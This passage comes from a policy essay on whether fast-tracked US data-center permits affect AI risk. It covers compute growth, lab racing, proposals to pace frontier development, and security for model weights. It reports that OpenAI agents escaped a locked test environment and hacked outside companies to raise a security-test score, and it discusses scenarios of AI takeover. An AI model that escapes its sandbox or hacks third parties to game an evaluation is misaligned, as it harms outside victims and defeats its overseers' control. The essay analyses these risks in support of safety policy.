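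It also leaves out better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same chips. Some of them help more as training runs grow. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. An extra 4% of compute could therefore be worth slightly more than 4%. Chips also differ in how well they run finished models. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

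Even with generous allowances for all this, the federal shortcuts probably make frontier models arrive days or weeks sooner. The build-out as a whole matters far more, and most of it would have happened without the shortcuts.

### What a few weeks are worth

Extra time reduces risk only if somebody can use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause would have been of little use in 2023, when some people first called for one, because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone much. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

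Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI systems began to speed up the building of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

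If he is right that research time has become more valuable, finishing construction a month sooner now does more harm to preparation than it would have in 2023. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* forecasts that AI will fully automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, and argues that a slowdown by AI developers would do the most good after that. QTS expects to begin its two fast-tracked buildings in Virginia by January 2028. Many of the projects now seeking permits could therefore open in the years when the paper most favors a slowdown.

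A new data center can also help safety researchers, because some safety experiments need a great deal of compute. How much it helps depends on how the owner allocates the machines, and no permit controls that allocation.

Legislators work on a longer timescale. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which in four years went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress took almost two years after the energy emergency declaration to pass a permitting law that members of both parties wanted. Speeding up construction by a few weeks would have little effect on a law on frontier models compared with another two years of growth in compute.

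### The case for building at home

Some companies that warn of catastrophe from AI also asked the government in 2025 to help them build data centers faster. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. In its July report, *Build AI in America*, the company said the industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and predicted that training a single frontier model would require a five-gigawatt data center by then. It wanted the government to lease federal land, review the environmental effects of many sites at once, and speed up power lines and grid connections. OpenAI had already asked for NEPA exclusions and priority for equipment. In its October letter, it urged the government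 to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the country had added in 2024.

Both companies would profit from these measures, but there is also a serious safety argument for them. A government can inspect a data center on its own territory, demand records from the owner and, in an extreme case, cut off the power. It has much less control over a site in another country, even when an American company rents it. If strict limits on frontier training ever become necessary, they will be easier to enforce when most of the machines are under one legal system.

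The United States already has most of this advantage. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Some compute would go abroad under any permit policy. In September 2026, Anthropic signed its first data center lease in Australia, for a campus of up to 2.16 gigawatts, according to *AI安全争论愈演愈烈，呼吁减速的Anthropic为何仍在扩张算力？* (2026) in the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). The site will reportedly be used to answer users' requests, not to train models.

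Training sites matter most for control, so a policy aimed at control would favor them, but Order 14318 does not distinguish them from other data centers. American jurisdiction also helps only if there are American rules to apply, and the federal government has removed most of the rules it had for frontier developers.

### Who can spend a lead

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously, have described how the United States could use its lead over China to slow down and do safety work, then speed up again if China came close. They put the lead at four to eight months but estimate that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

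In their example, which uses invented numbers, racing at full speed leads to a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation reduces that to about 40%, with the United States still ahead. A 40% risk would be unacceptable in any other industry, but a lead would still be worth having if it made such a reduction possible.

Faster permits would lengthen the American lead only slightly. If the shortcuts bring compute online 11 days sooner, they add roughly 11 days to a lead of several months. Anyone who dismisses the danger from the shortcuts because the effect is small must dismiss this benefit for the same reason.

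It is also unclear which company would use the United States' lead over China to slow down. The United States is several months ahead, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to one another. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its American rivals long before China overtakes any of them. Faster construction supplies compute to all of these companies, so it doesn't make slowing down easier for any of them.

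Companies sometimes slow down alone. Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that it had delayed its next major training run by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that a company will wait much less time on its own than it would if its competitors had to wait too.

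In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices, partly because employees consider those practices when choosing where to work. He admits that his strategy contains a conflict, because "being ahead also accelerates the field."

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by Anthropic might protect its lead. Jensen Huang, who said the AI industry needed no new laws, also had a commercial interest, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips.

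### Money already committed

A company that has built or leased very large data centers also has more to lose from a later slowdown. An October issue of the same newsletter by Parekh put Anthropic's data center leases at about $530 billion and its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and more than 15 in 2028. On June 10, 2026, Amodei again called for governments to be able to block dangerous models. The same day, a group of investors announced a plan to raise about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of compute, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026).

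The rest of the industry is in a similar position. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would soon exceed the cash from their operations. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A company in that position has a strong reason to fight any rule that would leave its chips idle. Its lenders and the towns that depend on its taxes would probably support it. Umatilla, for example, declared an emergency when Oregon only paused some permits.

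How hard AI companies fight a rule should depend on what it restricts. Customers pay to use finished models, so a company could keep most of its income under a limit on training if it could still sell its existing models. MacCarthy and Klaus think a slower build-out could even help developers by turning their attention to useful applications. But if existing models don't earn enough to cover data center rent, executives would want better models quickly, and they could tell Congress that a slowdown threatened jobs and pensions.

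### Whether the sites are secure

The case for building data centers in the United States depends on the models staying there. A thief needs only a copy of a model's weights, which would fit on a few storage devices. If Chinese agents copied a new American model soon after training, faster construction would have helped China too.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project think American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state. They therefore argue that the United States could gain a larger lead by slowing development and rushing to improve security than by racing.

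In the Action Plan, the White House promised new technical standards for high-security AI data centers for military and intelligence use. Defense, intelligence and standards officials are to write them with help from industry. According to the full text archived by AGORA, the goal is to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." For commercial data centers, the White House focused on keeping out foreign adversaries' hardware and software. It also recommended that officials work with developers to protect their models from hackers and disloyal employees, but it did not make any protection compulsory.

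The government does not appear to have published the promised standards, and some may be classified. General computer security standards, including NIST's catalog of security controls and the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, do not focus on frontier model weights. In 2024, RAND proposed five levels of security for these weights, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when a model is one of their top targets. RAND's researchers thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level.

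Fast-tracked projects do not have to reach any of these levels, since neither Order 14318 nor FAST-41 requires a developer to protect its model weights. A developer may still face security requirements if it leases a military site or sells computing to the government. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation included security requirements for model weights and infrastructure, so at least one large developer wanted stricter rules than the government was setting.

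Faster construction could make security weaknesses last longer. Separate networks, controlled entrances and shielded rooms are fairly cheap to include at the design stage but cost far more to add to a building full of working servers. A site finished before the government has a security standard may therefore fall short of it for years, which is a good reason to write the standard quickly.

Cyberattacks are getting cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could use security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Data centers also run a great deal of software with the same delay between publishing a fix and installing it.

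### Building fast and developing slowly

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the first signatories. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown but, as Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not ask for an immediate one.

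Amodei went further that September, proposing that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. On November 30 he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

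He published the plan five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought this made legislation more likely, though the White House might resist it.

Fast construction is compatible with most of these ideas because they limit how developers use compute, not how much they own. The AI Futures Project mentions limits on the supply of compute but prefers other methods. Its researchers described their proposals as tentative, having spent less than a week on them.

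| Proposed limit | Effect of having more data centers |
|---|---|
| Companies use all their compute to serve customers for a time | No training during the pause, but much more compute for it afterward |
| At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | The remaining 5% grows along with total capacity |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Companies can run more copies of the older models |
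| A new model waits 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next (Amodei) | The wait stays the same, but work goes faster afterward |
| Independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk | None, if the assessors take the extra compute into account |

A limit set as a percentage of a company's compute weakens as its total compute grows. Suppose a company now uses half its compute for research and training, and a new rule cuts that share to 5%. If its total compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, in about 23 months that 5% will equal the amount it used for research and training before the rule. The AI Futures Project would have regulators measure what models can do and adjust the percentages, so the rule could keep up with this growth if the regulators had enough staff and authority.

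If construction continued at the same rate during a complete pause, companies would have 3.3 times as much compute when the pause ended a year later, and progress could be faster than before. The researchers call this unused compute "dry tinder" and worry about it more under a long international agreement than under a short American one.

All these limits require someone to check how companies use their machines. The AI Futures Project thinks that evaluators inside the companies, backed by the government, would be enough for American rules. An agreement with China would need stronger evidence, such as monitoring devices on the data centers' network connections. These devices should be easier to install during construction than in a data center that is already running.

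The government could offer faster permits to developers who install monitoring equipment and protect their model weights. Biden had planned to attach similar conditions to leases on federal land. A developer who disliked the terms could still build on private land, so the offer would have to save enough time to be worth accepting.
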